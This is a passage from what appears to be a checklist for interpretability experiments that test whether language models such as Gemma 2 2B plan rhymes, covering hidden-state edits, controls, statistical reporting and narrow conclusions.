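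4. Check that the edit changed the hidden state and that the software reads the right values. Jacopin's earlier code reported rhyme features as active at the final token when their true activation was zero.
5. Choose a measure that registers partial effects, and make sure that the edit can't satisfy it just by inserting its own word.
6. Report raw counts, the rate without the edit, the highest rate that the edit could have produced, and an interval that treats each prompt as the unit.
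7. Name the smallest effect that matters before running the experiment, and say whether the interval excludes it.
8. Run a positive control and report how often the method succeeds there, separately for each kind and size of plan.
9. Name the kinds of plan that the method would miss.
10. Keep the conclusion as narrow as the evidence. For Gemma 2 2B, it could read: "In seven pairings of poems, replacing the hidden state at the line break redirected the rhyme in about half a percentage point more lines than usual. We did not test whether the model keeps the rhyme elsewhere."
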